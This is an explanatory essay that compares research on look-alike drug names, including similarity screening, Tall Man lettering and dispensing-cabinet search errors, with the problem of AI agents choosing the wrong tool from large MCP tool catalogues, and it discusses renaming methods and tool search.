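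That 91% probably overstates how much physicians favor common names when they substitute one name for another. The researchers deliberately included many rare names, and most of the names that could replace a rare name are more common than it is. They also left out 433 of the physicians' 1,408 substitutions because the substituted drug wasn't in their prescribing data, and drugs missing from such data are likely to be rare. If all 433 substituted drugs were rarer than the intended ones, the figure would fall to 63%.

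The mix-ups in Chicago went the opposite way, from the common cyclosporine to the rare cycloserine, so misperception seems an unlikely explanation. As Lambert and colleagues point out, the two names were next to each other on the order screen, so it seems more likely that people selected the wrong line by accident. A similarity score (BI-SIM gives this pair 0.83) flags the risk whichever the cause, but it can't predict which name will replace the other.

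### Testing names on people

Researchers can also test whether a name is confusing by making it hard to read, hear or remember and counting the errors. In a study led by Scott Schroeder, which Lambert and colleagues summarise, 80 doctors, nurses, pharmacists, technicians and lay people took tests of vision, hearing and short-term memory on pairs of confusable drug names. The researchers compared the results with the rates at which a large pharmacy chain had confused the same pairs. The best-fitting model explained 37% of the variance in the chain's error rates. For a second chain, the laboratory data explained 45%.

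However, regulators approve one name at a time, and each can be confused with several others. Hydroxyzine, for example, can be mistaken for hydralazine, hydrocet, thorazine or hydrochlorothiazide. In *Psycholinguistic tests predict real-world drug name confusion error rates*, Lambert, Schroeder and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether a name's overall error rate in the laboratory matched its overall error rate in pharmacies. Nineteen pharmacists and 18 technicians took the tests on 77 names. The average error rate across the tests correlated with the logarithm-adjusted error rate at a national pharmacy chain (r = 0.50), accounting for about a quarter of the variance.

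An earlier analysis of this work, in the 2017 report, found weaker correlations of 0.16 to 0.40. The pharmacy error rates include only errors that staff noticed and reported, and noise in those reports would tend to make any real relationship look weaker than it is. The tests seem to be a useful but incomplete guide to which names will be confused. They have been checked against these error rates, which are closer to the real outcome than a published list of similar names.

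A raw error rate from such a test means little by itself, because the researchers make the names hard to identify on purpose. Lambert and colleagues therefore mix new names with control names already on the market and check whether a new name's error rate falls in the extreme range of the controls. In four experiments, this method picked out some names that had previously been withdrawn because people confused them. It doesn't depend on a theory of what makes names similar, so it could be applied to tools almost unchanged.

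### Near-duplicates in tool catalogues

For tools, researchers mostly compare meaning instead of spelling. They use an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two lists $u$ and $v$,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

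*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) measures similarity among 2,756 real tools, after removing duplicates. Only 2.8% had a near-duplicate at a cosine of 0.70 or more, and 0.5% at 0.85. At every threshold, all near-duplicates were on the same server as their partners, typically in a family such as list_x, get_x and create_x. If this holds up, most of the worst pairs each have a single developer, who could rename the tools without consulting anyone.

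Overlap looks far more common in other counts. Microsoft researchers collected nearly 1,500 MCP servers and found tools with identical names, as well as names with similar meanings, such as search, web_search, bing_search and google_search. Microsoft's *Tool-space Interference* adds that model providers reject a request if two tools in its list have the same name, so the software has to rename one of them, for example by adding the server's name in front. tianpan.co's *MCP Server Sprawl* (2026) reports 775 name collisions, apparently from the same survey, with the name "search" on 32 different servers.

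These findings are compatible. Two tools called "search" would score low on similarity of meaning if one description were about scientific papers and the other about a shop's stock. Removing duplicates before counting also lowers the rate, and duplicates are common. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 32.3% of MCP projects appear in more than one marketplace.

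Counting tools by function gives the highest estimate of overlap. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) sorts tools into 58,915 capabilities. It puts 143,202 tools in software development and the other 85% in other fields, which implies a total of around 950,000, or about 16 tools per capability. Many tools that share a capability would never appear in the same agent's tool list, but a developer who connects several servers from one field could easily end up with two that do the same job.

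The result also depends heavily on the embedding model. *DisasterBench* (2026) compares the descriptions of 26 tools (325 pairs) using two models, and the share of pairs scoring above 0.80 was 0.6% with one and 92.9% with the other. A threshold such as POCA's 70 works because everyone runs the same program, and no tool catalogue has an equivalent standard.

### Do models confuse the tools that score as similar?

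No published study appears to have compared similarity scores for many pairs of tools with how often models confuse each pair, as Schroeder and his colleagues did with drug names and laboratory tests. The available evidence is indirect and mixed.

*JTPRO* (2026) comes fairly close to answering this. It identifies 109 tools, out of 500, that share a name prefix such as get_ip_ with at least one other tool, and says models frequently choose wrongly within these groups. But it gives the groups' similarity scores and not their error rates. The scores also show that a shared prefix is a poor guide to shared meaning. Descriptions in one get_page group had a cosine similarity of 0.85, while those in a search_by group had only 0.28.

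Experiments on other kinds of distractor suggest that similarity matters. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), models answered less accurately and reasoned at greater length when irrelevant text in the context was more similar to the question. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026), models had to find the right item among stored memories. They scored 18 to 47 percentage points higher with distractors of mixed types than with the others, but nearly identical distractors were no harder than ones that were merely of the same type. If the same is true of tools, a precise similarity score may add little to knowing that two tools belong to the same category.

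*CreativityBench* (2026) found evidence of the opposite effect in tasks that ask a model to find an everyday object that could serve as a makeshift tool. Adding more objects made the tasks harder, but models did better when the wrong objects had similar uses to the right one, perhaps because several such objects drew attention to the property that mattered. Choosing between two functions is quite different, and in software the similar tool would often be the one an agent calls by mistake. Still, the result is a reason to measure whether similar tools cause more errors rather than assume they do.

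Some wrong choices have little to do with similarity between tools. In an example from *Outcome-Aware Tool Selection for Semantic Routers* (2026), a user requests discount codes for hotels or flights. An embedding search chose TripTool over the correct tool, Discount, because the request's wording resembled TripTool's description, which mentioned a discounted hotel. The test catalogue in *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) includes near-duplicates such as search_emails and search_email_ids, but also update_event, which is the wrong choice only until the agent knows which event to update. Comparing names would not reveal that error. It also would not reveal the overlap in Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, where an agent system can handle a GitHub task through a command line, a web browser or GitHub's own server.

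### A screen for tool names

A pre-release screen modelled on drug-name review would first look for identical names. It would then compute a spelling score for each pair of names and an embedding score for each pair of descriptions, and list the closest matches for each tool. This takes little computation because the 58 tools in Anthropic's example form only 1,653 pairs, compared with more than 112 million for drugs.

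The next step would be a behavioural test. A developer would write requests that clearly need tool $a$, run them with the full menu, and count how often the model calls tool $b$ instead:

$$c(a \to b) = \frac{\text{calls to } b \text{ when the task needs } a}{\text{requests that need } a}.$$

Testing each tool on the 58-tool menu with 100 requests would take 5,800 runs and would show every common confusion, including ones that no similarity score predicted. Lambert's team had to recruit pharmacists and blur the names to get enough errors, but a developer can test the actual model on ordinary requests. Similarity scores are therefore arguably unnecessary for a fixed menu.

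Similarity scores would be more useful to someone publishing a server, who can't know which other tools will be on the menu. To build hard test menus, *ToolMATH* (2026) scores each candidate tool by its highest cosine similarity to any of the correct tools and uses the 100 highest-scoring candidates as distractors. A server's developer could search public catalogues in the same way and include the closest outside tools in the tests. FDA reviewers do roughly the same when they use POCA to find names worth a closer look.

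Spelling scores would need particular care because they penalise a useful convention. Generic drug names contain stems that show what a drug does, such as the -lukast in montelukast, which marks a group of asthma drugs. *Patient Safety in Medication Nomenclature* (Bryan, Aronson and colleagues, 2015) reports that names with the same stem are often fewer than five edits apart, so the part that carries the meaning also makes the names easier to confuse. For similar reasons, FDA advises companies against using their own name in several brand names. Anthropic, by contrast, advises putting the service's name first in tool names, which separates Asana's tools from Jira's but makes all of Asana's look more alike. This may be worthwhile for an agent, since it probably relies more on meaning than on the look of a word, but nobody seems to have measured how much confusion it adds within a single service.

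No score has a validated cut-off for such a screen, and nobody knows whether models favour familiar tools the way clinicians favour familiar drugs. If models lean towards names that were common in their training data, the screen would need an estimate of how common each name was. Pharmacists' eyesight changes little from year to year, but a model's confusion rates could change with its next version, so a developer would have to repeat the tests at every upgrade.

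The most important step still missing for AI tools is to check test results against errors in real use, as Schroeder and his colleagues did for drugs. They could do this because pharmacy chains had kept records of which drugs were mistakenly dispensed in place of others. A developer would need the same kind of record for tool calls, along with a count of how often each tool was the right one. No company appears to have published such a record.

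## Does making similar names look different prevent errors?

A high similarity score is most useful before a name reaches the market. Most of the drugs on the US confusion lists have had their names for decades, and renaming one would mean changing every label, database and textbook that contains it. Tall Man lettering is an easier remedy because it changes only the capitalization. For example, the cancer drugs vinblastine and vincristine become vinBLAStine and vinCRIStine.

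Lambert, Schroeder and Galanter explain in *Does Tall Man lettering prevent drug name confusion errors?* that if errors of visual perception cause some mix-ups, making the names look more different should prevent some of them. This reasoning applies only when someone misreads a name, not when a doctor has the wrong drug in mind or accidentally selects the wrong line of a menu.

### From sixteen pairs to common practice

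In the spring of 2001, the FDA's generic drugs office sent 142 letters asking manufacturers to put the capitals on their labels. The letters covered 16 look-alike pairs, including hydroxyzine and hydralazine, according to the FDA's *Name Differentiation Project*. Compliance was voluntary and still is. The FDA now considers each pair separately, weighing how similar the names are, what mix-ups have been reported and how much harm a mix-up could do.

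ISMP has kept its own, longer list since 2008. Many hospitals began using the capitals after the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, recommended them in 2007 (Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, *Tall Man Lettering Falls Short as Error Prevention Strategy*). The Commission recommends the capitals but does not require them (ISMP, 2023).

ISMP uses the CD3 rule where it can to decide which letters to capitalise. The first step leaves the letters that the two names share at the start in lower case and capitalises the rest, which gives hydrOXYZINE and hydrALAZINE. The second step returns the letters they share at the end to lower case, which gives hydrOXYzine and hydrALAzine. The published list nonetheless has hydrALAZINE, possibly because the capitals also have to distinguish that drug from hydrochlorothiazide and hydromorphone.

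Each drug name gets only one pattern of capitals, even if it resembles several other names. ISMP lists clonazePAM with five similar names. The capitals in clonazePAM distinguish it from cloNIDine and cloZAPine, but they highlight letters it shares with LORazepam, which also ends in "pam". ISMP Canada's *Principles for the Application of TALLman Lettering in Canada* advises using the capitals for a specific confusable pair or group, which is easier in theory than in a pharmacy that stocks all six drugs.

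### What the laboratory experiments found

*A systematic literature review of LASA error interventions* (Bryan, Aronson and colleagues) found six controlled experiments, all laboratory tests of Tall Man lettering. The capitals helped in four of them, but the reviewers rated the evidence as low in quality overall and called the method marginally effective. A broader review, *A systematic literature review on strategies to avoid look-alike errors of labels* (Larmené-Beld, Alting and Taxis, 2018), found fewer errors with Tall Man lettering in six of seven experiments. The table lists some of these results with newer ones, including an experiment with hospital pharmacists from *Combination of Tall-man Lettering and Symbol Prefixing to Improve Drug Identification* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2023).

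| Task | Participants | Errors in lower case | Errors with Tall Man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a named pack among 20 | 20 lay people | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Notice that a list of five names contains the look-alike and not the name just shown | 127 health professionals | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| See a name for a fifth of a second, then pick it from two | 26 pharmacists | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Say whether two names on a screen are the same | 40 student pharmacists | 9.8% | 4.5% |
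| Spot the one label that changes among 16 | 80 health professionals and lay people | 14.1% | 4.9% |
| Pick a named syringe from a set of ten | 30 intensive-care nurses | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| Say whether a name matches one just shown | 102 lay people | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| Memorise a name, find it on a mock pharmacy shelf and scan it | 40 nurses | 2.2% | 2.7% |

Ruth Filik and her colleagues tracked participants' eyes as they searched among 20 packs. With Tall Man lettering, participants looked at the wrong packs for 1.42 seconds instead of 1.90, and 4.6 times instead of 5.6. So they rejected wrong names sooner, which is roughly how the capitals are meant to work.

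Other results suggest that the contrast between capitals and small letters explains only part of the benefit. In Darker, Gerrett and colleagues' *The influence of 'Tall Man' lettering on errors of visual perception* (2011), health professionals saw a name and then chose between it and its look-alike. According to Larmené-Beld and colleagues' figures, they erred on 22% of lower-case names and on 16% to 18% of names in three versions of Tall Man lettering. They also erred on 16% of names printed entirely in capitals, which highlight no difference between the names, so larger letters may simply be easier to read. The student pharmacists in the table made fewer errors with bold type (3.3%) or colour (2.8%) than with Tall Man lettering alone.

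Capitals can also make people readier to answer "different" whatever they see. In another of Filik's experiments, 56 adults judged whether two names were the same. Tall Man lettering raised the share of different pairs that they correctly called different from 82.8% to 88.9%, but the share of identical pairs that they wrongly called different also rose, from 19.6% to 22.3%. Psychologists separate the two effects with a measure of discrimination,

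$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of different pairs called different, $F$ is the share of identical pairs called different, and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Here $d'$ rises only from about 1.80 to 1.98. On these group averages, roughly two-thirds of the six-point gain comes from a greater readiness to say "different" and the rest from seeing the difference better. Some extra suspicion may be welcome in a pharmacy, but it costs time when the drug is right.

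Filik's team found that Tall Man lettering sped people up only if they had been told its purpose. Bryan and colleagues call this a "quasi-placebo effect", in which people who know why the capitals are there become more wary of look-alike names.

Familiarity with the drugs can remove the benefit of Tall Man lettering. *Applying Change Detection to Test the Noticeability of Componants of Medical Labels* (DeHenau, 2010) used a task in which two pictures of 16 labels alternated, each shown for 240 milliseconds with a grey screen for 80 milliseconds in between. One label changed to its look-alike and back, and participants had to spot it. Tall Man lettering made everyone faster, nurses most of all. But in further results from this task, which DeHenau and her colleagues published in 2016, the lettering helped health professionals who knew one name of a pair and not those who knew both. Pharmacists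 who handle a confusable pair every week presumably know both names, so the lettering may not help them.

Some of the more lifelike tasks showed no clear benefit from Tall Man lettering. In Irwin, Mearns and colleagues' *The effect of proximity, Tall Man lettering and time pressure* (2013), 60 lay people and 28 pharmacy staff looked for a drug among mock packets on a screen. The lettering made no difference to either group, but having several similar names nearby made the lay people less accurate and the pharmacy staff slower. The nurses who searched a mock shelf did slightly worse with Tall Man lettering, though the difference could easily be chance. The intensive-care nurses, who used real syringes in a real hospital unit, did much better with it, but they made only nine errors in total. Neither of these two tests settles whether the lettering helps.

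Memory may explain some of the disagreement. In two of three experiments that Bryan and colleagues describe, student and practising nurses told names apart better with bold Tall Man letters. In the third, which tested recognition memory, the letters lowered practising nurses' accuracy from 96.6% to 87.2%.

Most of these tasks also give the capitals an advantage they often lack in practice. Liang and colleagues showed each name in the same lettering both times, so a pharmacist who saw DaivoNEX could look for the same pattern of capitals again. A doctor who has a drug in mind, or a pharmacist reading an order in plain type, has no pattern of capitals to look for.

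### Forty-two children's hospitals

Zhong, Feinstein and colleagues (2015), in *Tall Man lettering and potential prescription errors*, looked for the effect in pharmacy data from more than 1.6 million stays at 42 US children's hospitals between 2004 and 2012. They chose 12 look-alike, sound-alike errors to count before looking at the trend, according to a US government summary, AHRQ PSNet's *Tall Man lettering and potential prescription errors*. They counted a potential error whenever an order for one drug in a pair changed to the other within a short time, which suggests somebody had noticed the wrong drug and corrected it.

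The study was an interrupted time series. Such a study uses the trend before a change to predict what would have happened without it. In its usual form, the model is

$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 A_t + \beta_3 (t - t_0) A_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $y_t$ is the error rate in period $t$, and $A_t$ is 0 before the change at time $t_0$ and 1 afterwards. A sudden drop would make $\beta_2$ negative, and a gradual improvement would make $\beta_3$ negative.

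The researchers found that the error rate did not change abruptly around 2007, when the Joint Commission made its recommendation, or decline as the practice spread. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where study leader Chris Feudtner works, puts the overall rate at about 0.9 potential errors per 1,000 hospital stays.

That is around 1,500 events, or four per hospital per year. If they were spread evenly over the nine years, a simple comparison of the periods before and after 2007 would have a good chance of detecting a fall of about 15%. An interrupted time series also has to estimate the trends, so the fall would need to be somewhat larger for it to have the same chance. The study could therefore well have missed a modest benefit. Several laboratory experiments would suggest a fall of a third or more, and a sudden fall of that size should have shown up if most of the hospitals had adopted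 the capitals at about the same time.

Larmené-Beld and colleagues point out that the study's researchers could not tell whether or when each hospital started using Tall Man lettering, or for which names. Some manufacturers had presumably changed their labels after the FDA's 2001 letters, before the study's data begin. Each problem would make the change the study was looking for harder to detect.

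How errors are counted also matters. Counting changed orders detects a doctor's wrong choice on a screen, but not a nurse's wrong choice at a drug cabinet, where printed capitals might help more. It also misses errors that nobody caught. If the capitals helped staff notice wrong orders, corrections could increase even while fewer patients received the wrong drug.

### Whether to wait for proof

Lambert and colleagues praised the hospital study for testing the method in real care, but they did not think its null result settled the question. They saw limited laboratory support for the capitals and no evidence that the capitals prevent errors in clinical practice. They judged the evidence as a whole to be incomplete and conflicting, and called for a definitive study.

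ISMP replied that waiting for irrefutable proof undervalues the findings already available. It blames the mixed findings largely on weak studies and differences in method. It calls Tall Man lettering "simple and straightforward" and recommends it as one measure among many. ISMP has also joined a four-year project, led by Lambert and funded by the FDA, that compares ways of marking drug names and tests whether the capitals reduce selection errors. The project was still under way in 2023.

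ISMP's argument is persuasive for a hospital whose software can switch the capitals on at no cost. It is weaker if the capitals replace a better safeguard. Feudtner wanted hospitals' resources to go to safeguards that work. Karet notes that clinicians still confuse morphine and HYDROmorphone despite efforts to distinguish the names.

The naming tests that Lambert and colleagues ran in the laboratory partly predict error rates in pharmacies, so they provide some evidence about practice. Larmené-Beld and colleagues treat an earlier result of that kind as a reason to expect Tall Man lettering to help in practice. But a test can identify the risky names without showing that changing their lettering will make them safer. To reduce errors, the lettering would also have to address their causes in the pharmacy.

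Those causes may have changed. On paper, a doctor typically wrote the right drug and somebody else misread the handwriting. With electronic ordering, the doctor is more likely to pick the wrong line from a menu, according to specialists quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Are electronic prescribing systems increasing the risk of 'look-alike sound-alike' medication errors?* (May 2026). In 2024 a three-week-old baby in the UK died after a doctor chose sodium acid phosphate instead of sodium chloride from a drop-down list. Capitals could have done little to distinguish those names, which already look different.

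In another case, staff recorded penicillin allergies as allergies to penicillamine, a different drug. On some allergy screens, typing "penicill" brings up only penicillamine, because the screen lists individual drugs and not groups such as penicillins. Changing the lettering can't prevent this error, because the correct option isn't on the list.

### What capitals do to a model

A person reading hydrOXYzine sees a familiar word with larger letters in the middle that draw the eye. A language model receives the word as tokens, not as an image, so the capitals' size has no effect on it. The capitals do change the tokens, and usually increase their number, because an unusual mixture of capital and small letters tends to break into shorter pieces than the plain spelling.

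Capitals could still change what the model does. People use capitals for emphasis, acronyms and constants in computer code, and a model trained on their text learns these uses. Renaming a tool notification-send-USER might therefore make the model give more weight to the word "user", or it might make the model treat the tool as a different kind of thing. We can't predict which from the human experiments, because researchers attribute the benefit in those to where people look.

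A model might also write the name in its more common spelling, notification-send-user. A pharmacist would know what that meant, but the agent's software would treat it as an invented tool.

Liang and colleagues note that the programs that compare drug names ignore capitals, so Tall Man lettering doesn't change two names' similarity score. They therefore also tried adding a hash sign in front of one name in each pair, as in #Daivonex and Daivobet. Pharmacists answered slightly faster, in 0.94 seconds instead of 0.98, but did not make significantly fewer errors. The researchers warn that people might learn to look for the symbol and stop reading the name. An added word that describes the tool's purpose avoids this problem, because a model that relies on it is using the right information.

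### Prefixes, suffixes and descriptions

The most common addition of this kind is the name of a service. When a service has many tools, Anthropic suggests also adding what each tool searches, as in asana_projects_search and asana_users_search. Whether the added words worked better at the start or the end of the name depended on the model, so Anthropic recommends that developers run their own tests to choose a scheme.

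Word order can matter because a model writes a name from left to right. Suppose a model divides its probability among four tools like this:

| | search | create |
|---|---|---|
| Asana | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Jira | 0.35 | 0.10 |

Suppose also that each word is one token and that the software always takes the most probable one. If the service comes first, the model writes "asana", because the probabilities of Asana's tools add up to 0.55, and then "search". If the action comes first, it writes "search" (0.65) and then "jira". The agent calls a different tool even though the probabilities are the same. A real model's probabilities would probably also change with the naming scheme, which would be another reason for the effects to vary between models.

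A tool's name has room for only a few words, but its description can explain more. Anthropic advises developers to describe a tool as they would to a new colleague, explaining the jargon, special formats and relationships between things that an experienced user already knows. It says improving descriptions is one of the most effective ways to improve tools, and that precise changes to them helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieve what was then the best result on SWE-bench Verified, a test of how well models fix real software faults. The company doesn't say how much of the improvement came from the descriptions, or how often the model had been choosing the wrong tool.

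A description can also state when not to use a tool. For notification-send-user, it might read: "Sends a private message to one person. To post to everyone in a channel, use notification-send-channel." Like Tall Man lettering, this draws attention to the difference between a particular pair, but it also explains that difference. As with clonazePAM, it covers only the similar names its writer thought of. If the developer later removes the channel tool from the menu, the description will direct the agent to a tool it no longer has.

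Worked examples, which show a sample request beside the correct call, could also help a model tell similar tools apart if they included requests that belong to the neighbouring tool. Anthropic mentions examples mainly as a way to fix invalid parameters. From a well-formed call to notification-send-user, a model can learn how to fill in the recipient, but little about when the channel tool would be the better choice.

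Anthropic's engineers also give Claude records of agents attempting a set of tasks and let it rewrite the tools. They then test the new tools on other tasks, held back to guard against tailoring a tool to a few known questions. For the company's internal Slack and Asana tools, the rewritten versions performed better than ones that its researchers or Claude had already written carefully. But Claude can change what a tool does and returns as well as its description, so the gains don't measure the effect of wording alone.

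### Names that a model expects

Lee and colleagues changed only the tools' names. Their method, PA-Tool, gives each tool the name the model would most likely have given it, on the theory that models work better with names like those in their training data. It does not try to make tools look different from one another.

The method starts from a tool's description. The model that will use the tool proposes 32 names for it, with enough randomness that the proposals vary. A program then gives each candidate $s_i$ a score for how many of the others resemble it:

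$$\phi(s_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \left[\, d(s_i, s_j) \le 0.2\,\ell_{\max} \,\right],$$

where $d$ is the edit distance, $\ell_{\max}$ is the length of the longest candidate, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the longest candidate has 20 characters, two names count as similar when no more than four edits separate them. So get_weather and fetch_weather, which are three edits apart, add to each other's scores, while weather_lookup gains nothing from either.

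The candidate with the highest score becomes the new name. If candidates tie, the program takes the one closest to the name the model writes when it always chooses the most probable token. The program renames parameters the same way and keeps a dictionary that links each new name to the original, so the underlying software doesn't have to change. Two tools with very similar descriptions can end up with the same name, and a further rule has to separate them.

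Lee and colleagues took the score from a method for detecting whether a test was in a model's training data. When a model repeatedly generates something that appeared often in that data, its outputs are very similar.

The researchers tested PA-Tool on four small models. One part of the MetaTool benchmark requires a model to distinguish tools with overlapping functions, so it is the closest match to a test of look-alike drugs. For comparison, two annotators with doctoral-level training and software backgrounds renamed the tools to be more intuitive. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

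| Model | Original names | Renamed by people | PA-Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.7 | 54.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6 | 65.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 55.0 | 58.6 | 65.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 61.5 | 69.3 | 70.4 |

Every model improved under both sets of names, by about six percentage points on average. This supports the confusable-names explanation, because the tasks, the menu and the models stayed the same, but it doesn't show that the names helped by being more distinct. The annotators wanted intuitive names, PA-Tool searches for familiar ones, and either kind may also describe the tool better.

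The new names sometimes lowered accuracy. On tasks that needed several tools, Qwen2.5-3B fell from 75.1% to 72.6% with either PA-Tool or the human names. Llama3.2-3B fell further with the human names, from 79.1% to 72.6%. The human names also made Qwen2.5-3B worse at recognising when no available tool suited the task. So a name that seems clearer to a software engineer can make a model less accurate.

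Asking the model for a single name instead of 32 proposals was also risky. Qwen2.5-3B's score on the tasks with several tools fell from 75.1% to 63.4%. Choosing the most common proposal worked about as well as PA-Tool in many of the tests and better in some, so the clustering step may matter less than collecting many proposals.

Most of the benefit seems to come from models inventing fewer tools. Errors in which a model wrote a plausible name for a tool that wasn't available fell by 80%, while other types of error fell by 19% to 24%. Lee and colleagues found that PA-Tool still helped when they restricted the model's output to valid names. For an agent that already has this restriction, about a fifth is a better estimate than 80% of how much new names might reduce wrong-tool errors.

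Even that figure comes from small models. On a second benchmark, RoTBench, PA-Tool raised Llama3.1-8B from 58.1% to 68.6%, still well below what the three commercial models scored with the original tool names. Lee and colleagues did not test the commercial models with renamed tools. A stronger model might gain less because it makes better use of the tool descriptions, or it might still benefit because it has strong expectations of its own about names.

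### Should the gains carry over to real use?

It would be unwise to count on capitals to prevent wrong-drug errors. The laboratory gains are real, but they come from people who are looking at a name and trying to read it correctly, and many wrong-drug errors happen in other ways. If misreading caused a third of the errors and the capitals prevented a third of those, the total would fall by only 11%, which would probably have been too small to detect in the study of children's hospitals. A hospital could reasonably keep the capitals for that possible benefit, but it shouldn't expect to see a drop in its error reports.

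Gains from relabelling tools are more likely to carry over from tests to real use. A pharmacist in an experiment knows that somebody is watching, has nothing else to do and sees names for a fraction of a second. A model receives the same kind of text in a test as in use, and a developer can make the two nearly identical by testing with the real menu and real user requests. Lee and colleagues also report improvements on API-Bank and τ-Bench, two benchmarks that score whole tasks, so choosing a better tool raises the score only if the agent also completes the task.

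The gains are likely to be narrow, though. PA-Tool draws its names from the model that will use them, so upgrading the model could undo the improvement, as could adding a server whose tools resemble the existing ones in ways nobody tested. Choosing names is hardest for the publisher of a public server, because many different models will use them.

Developers can at least run the field test that hospitals never managed, because they can randomly assign the old or new names to each session and know which names it used. If an agent chose the wrong tool on 2% of opportunities, it would take about 11,000 opportunities under each set of names to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 1.5%. A busy service might collect that many in a day, whereas the children's hospitals recorded about 1,500 potential errors in nine years.

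## Does a shorter menu or a search step reduce wrong choices?

On 26 December 2017, a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center was due for a scan and asked for something to ease her claustrophobia. Her doctor ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam. A nurse used an automated dispensing cabinet, which opens when staff select a drug on its screen, and took out vecuronium instead. Vecuronium paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. The patient's heart stopped, and she died the next day.

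ISMP's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* reconstructs the search from the federal inspectors' report. The nurse typed "VE" to search the patient's drug list. Nothing came up, because the cabinet searched generic names by default and Versed's generic name is midazolam. She then switched to the override, which lets staff take drugs that no pharmacist has checked for that patient. She typed "VE" again and selected the first result, which was vecuronium. As she took the vial out of the cabinet, she read the mixing instructions on the back but not the name on the front.

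According to the cabinet's log, a pharmacist had approved the order for Versed ten minutes before she took the vecuronium, so the right drug was presumably available all along, listed under M for midazolam.

Versed and vecuronium are not especially similar names. They are seven edits apart and share only one letter pair, so Lambert's rule, which flags names five or fewer edits apart, would have missed them. Both names fit the search only because the nurse entered two letters. The case is therefore better evidence that badly arranged choices cause errors than that similar names do, although she also overlooked several warnings. In 2022 a jury held her responsible and convicted her of criminally negligent homicide.

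PSQH's *Paralyzed by Mistakes* describes other searches that wrongly led to a paralysing drug. A pharmacy computer completed "cis" as cisatracurium when the order was for cisplatin, a cancer drug. In another case, a nurse didn't recognise Narcan on the cabinet's screen, which listed it by its generic name. She meant to ask a colleague for Narcan's generic name but said "Norcuron", a brand of vecuronium, and gave the patient vecuronium.

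### How many letters are enough?

At the time of the Vanderbilt error, cabinets from the main manufacturers showed results after one or two letters. ISMP has since recommended at least five. KFF Health News' *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away* (2022) found seven more reports of staff who typed three letters or fewer and then gave, or nearly gave, the wrong drug. In one, a nurse typed three letters and took ketorolac, a painkiller that can cause bleeding, instead of the anaesthetic ketamine, which a fourth letter would have distinguished from ketorolac.

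Typing a third letter would have removed vecuronium from the Vanderbilt nurse's results, but typing more letters would not have brought up Versed, because the cabinet was searching only generic names. ISMP therefore also asks manufacturers to make cabinets search brand and generic names together, or at least show which kind they are searching.

Michael Cohen, ISMP's president emeritus, told KFF Health News that requiring five letters would almost eliminate these errors, because few cabinets hold two drugs whose names start with the same five. Flynn, Mieure and Myers (2024), however, generated 20,020 lists of drug names from a database of 2,249 and found that isolating a single drug could take from 3 to 29 keystrokes, or 3 to 10 for drugs that would be especially dangerous if selected by mistake. ISMP's *Call to Action* (2024) reports that the longest overlap on a list was most often 14 letters,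 or 6 among high-risk drugs. These figures describe the worst pair on each list, so they don't contradict Cohen's claim about the typical drug in a cabinet.

ISMP now calls the five-letter rule an interim measure. It would prefer a search that updates with each letter typed and shows a drug only when one name is left. With such a search, a nurse looking for hydroxyzine would have to type eight letters to rule out hydroxychloroquine.

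Longer search terms fail more often because people misspell drug names. At one hospital chain, so many nurses put an S or a Z in "tranexamic acid" that managers posted the correct spelling. A nurse near Atlanta spent almost 20 minutes looking for Solu-Medrol, an anti-inflammatory drug, before she realised she had left out the hyphen. These reports describe individual cases, not rates, so they can't show whether the rule prevents more harm than it causes. They do show that a stricter search removes wrong drugs from the screen and sometimes the right one too.

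### Finding the tool and choosing it

An agent that searches for tools can also go wrong in two places. The search can leave out the right tool, or the model can pass it over once it is on the menu. If $R$ means that the right tool is on the menu and $C$ means that the model chooses it, then

$$P(C) = P(R) \times P(C \mid R).$$

When the menu contains every tool, $P(R)$ is 1, so accuracy depends only on the model's choice. Suppose a model chooses correctly 80% of the time from a full menu of 58 tools and 95% of the time from a menu of five that includes the right one.

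| Menu | Right tool is shown | Model chooses it once shown | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 58 tools | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Five tools, good search | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Five tools, poor search | 75% | 95% | 71% |

The shorter menu helps in the second row and hurts in the third. The shorter and longer menus do equally well when the search finds the right tool about 84% of the time (0.80/0.95).

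A search step has to be more accurate when the model already chooses well from the full menu. If a model chooses correctly from the full menu 98% of the time and from the short menu 99% of the time, the search must find the right tool in about 99% of cases to match the full menu's accuracy. The search may still be worth having, because a short menu uses far fewer tokens.

*Toolshed* (2024) used an early version of this approach. It measured how well an agent called tools with between 1 and 128 of them on the menu, and separately how well a search found tools in a catalogue of up to about 4,000. It then assumed that an agent given, for example, ten search results would do as well as one given ten tools directly. That may be too optimistic, because search results all resemble the request and so tend to resemble one another, and ten similar tools may be harder to choose between than ten assorted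 ones.

### Anthropic's tool search

With Anthropic's tool search, Claude starts with only a search tool and perhaps a few tools it uses often. When it needs another, it searches the names and descriptions in the catalogue, using either a text pattern or ordinary words. For searches in ordinary words, a standard formula called BM25 ranks the texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The software then adds the definitions of the best matches to the context, and Claude chooses among them.

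In internal tests that Anthropic published in November 2025, tool search raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Errors fell by about half for Opus 4 and by about two-fifths for Opus 4.5. As in the worked example, the model that was more accurate to begin with gained fewer percentage points.

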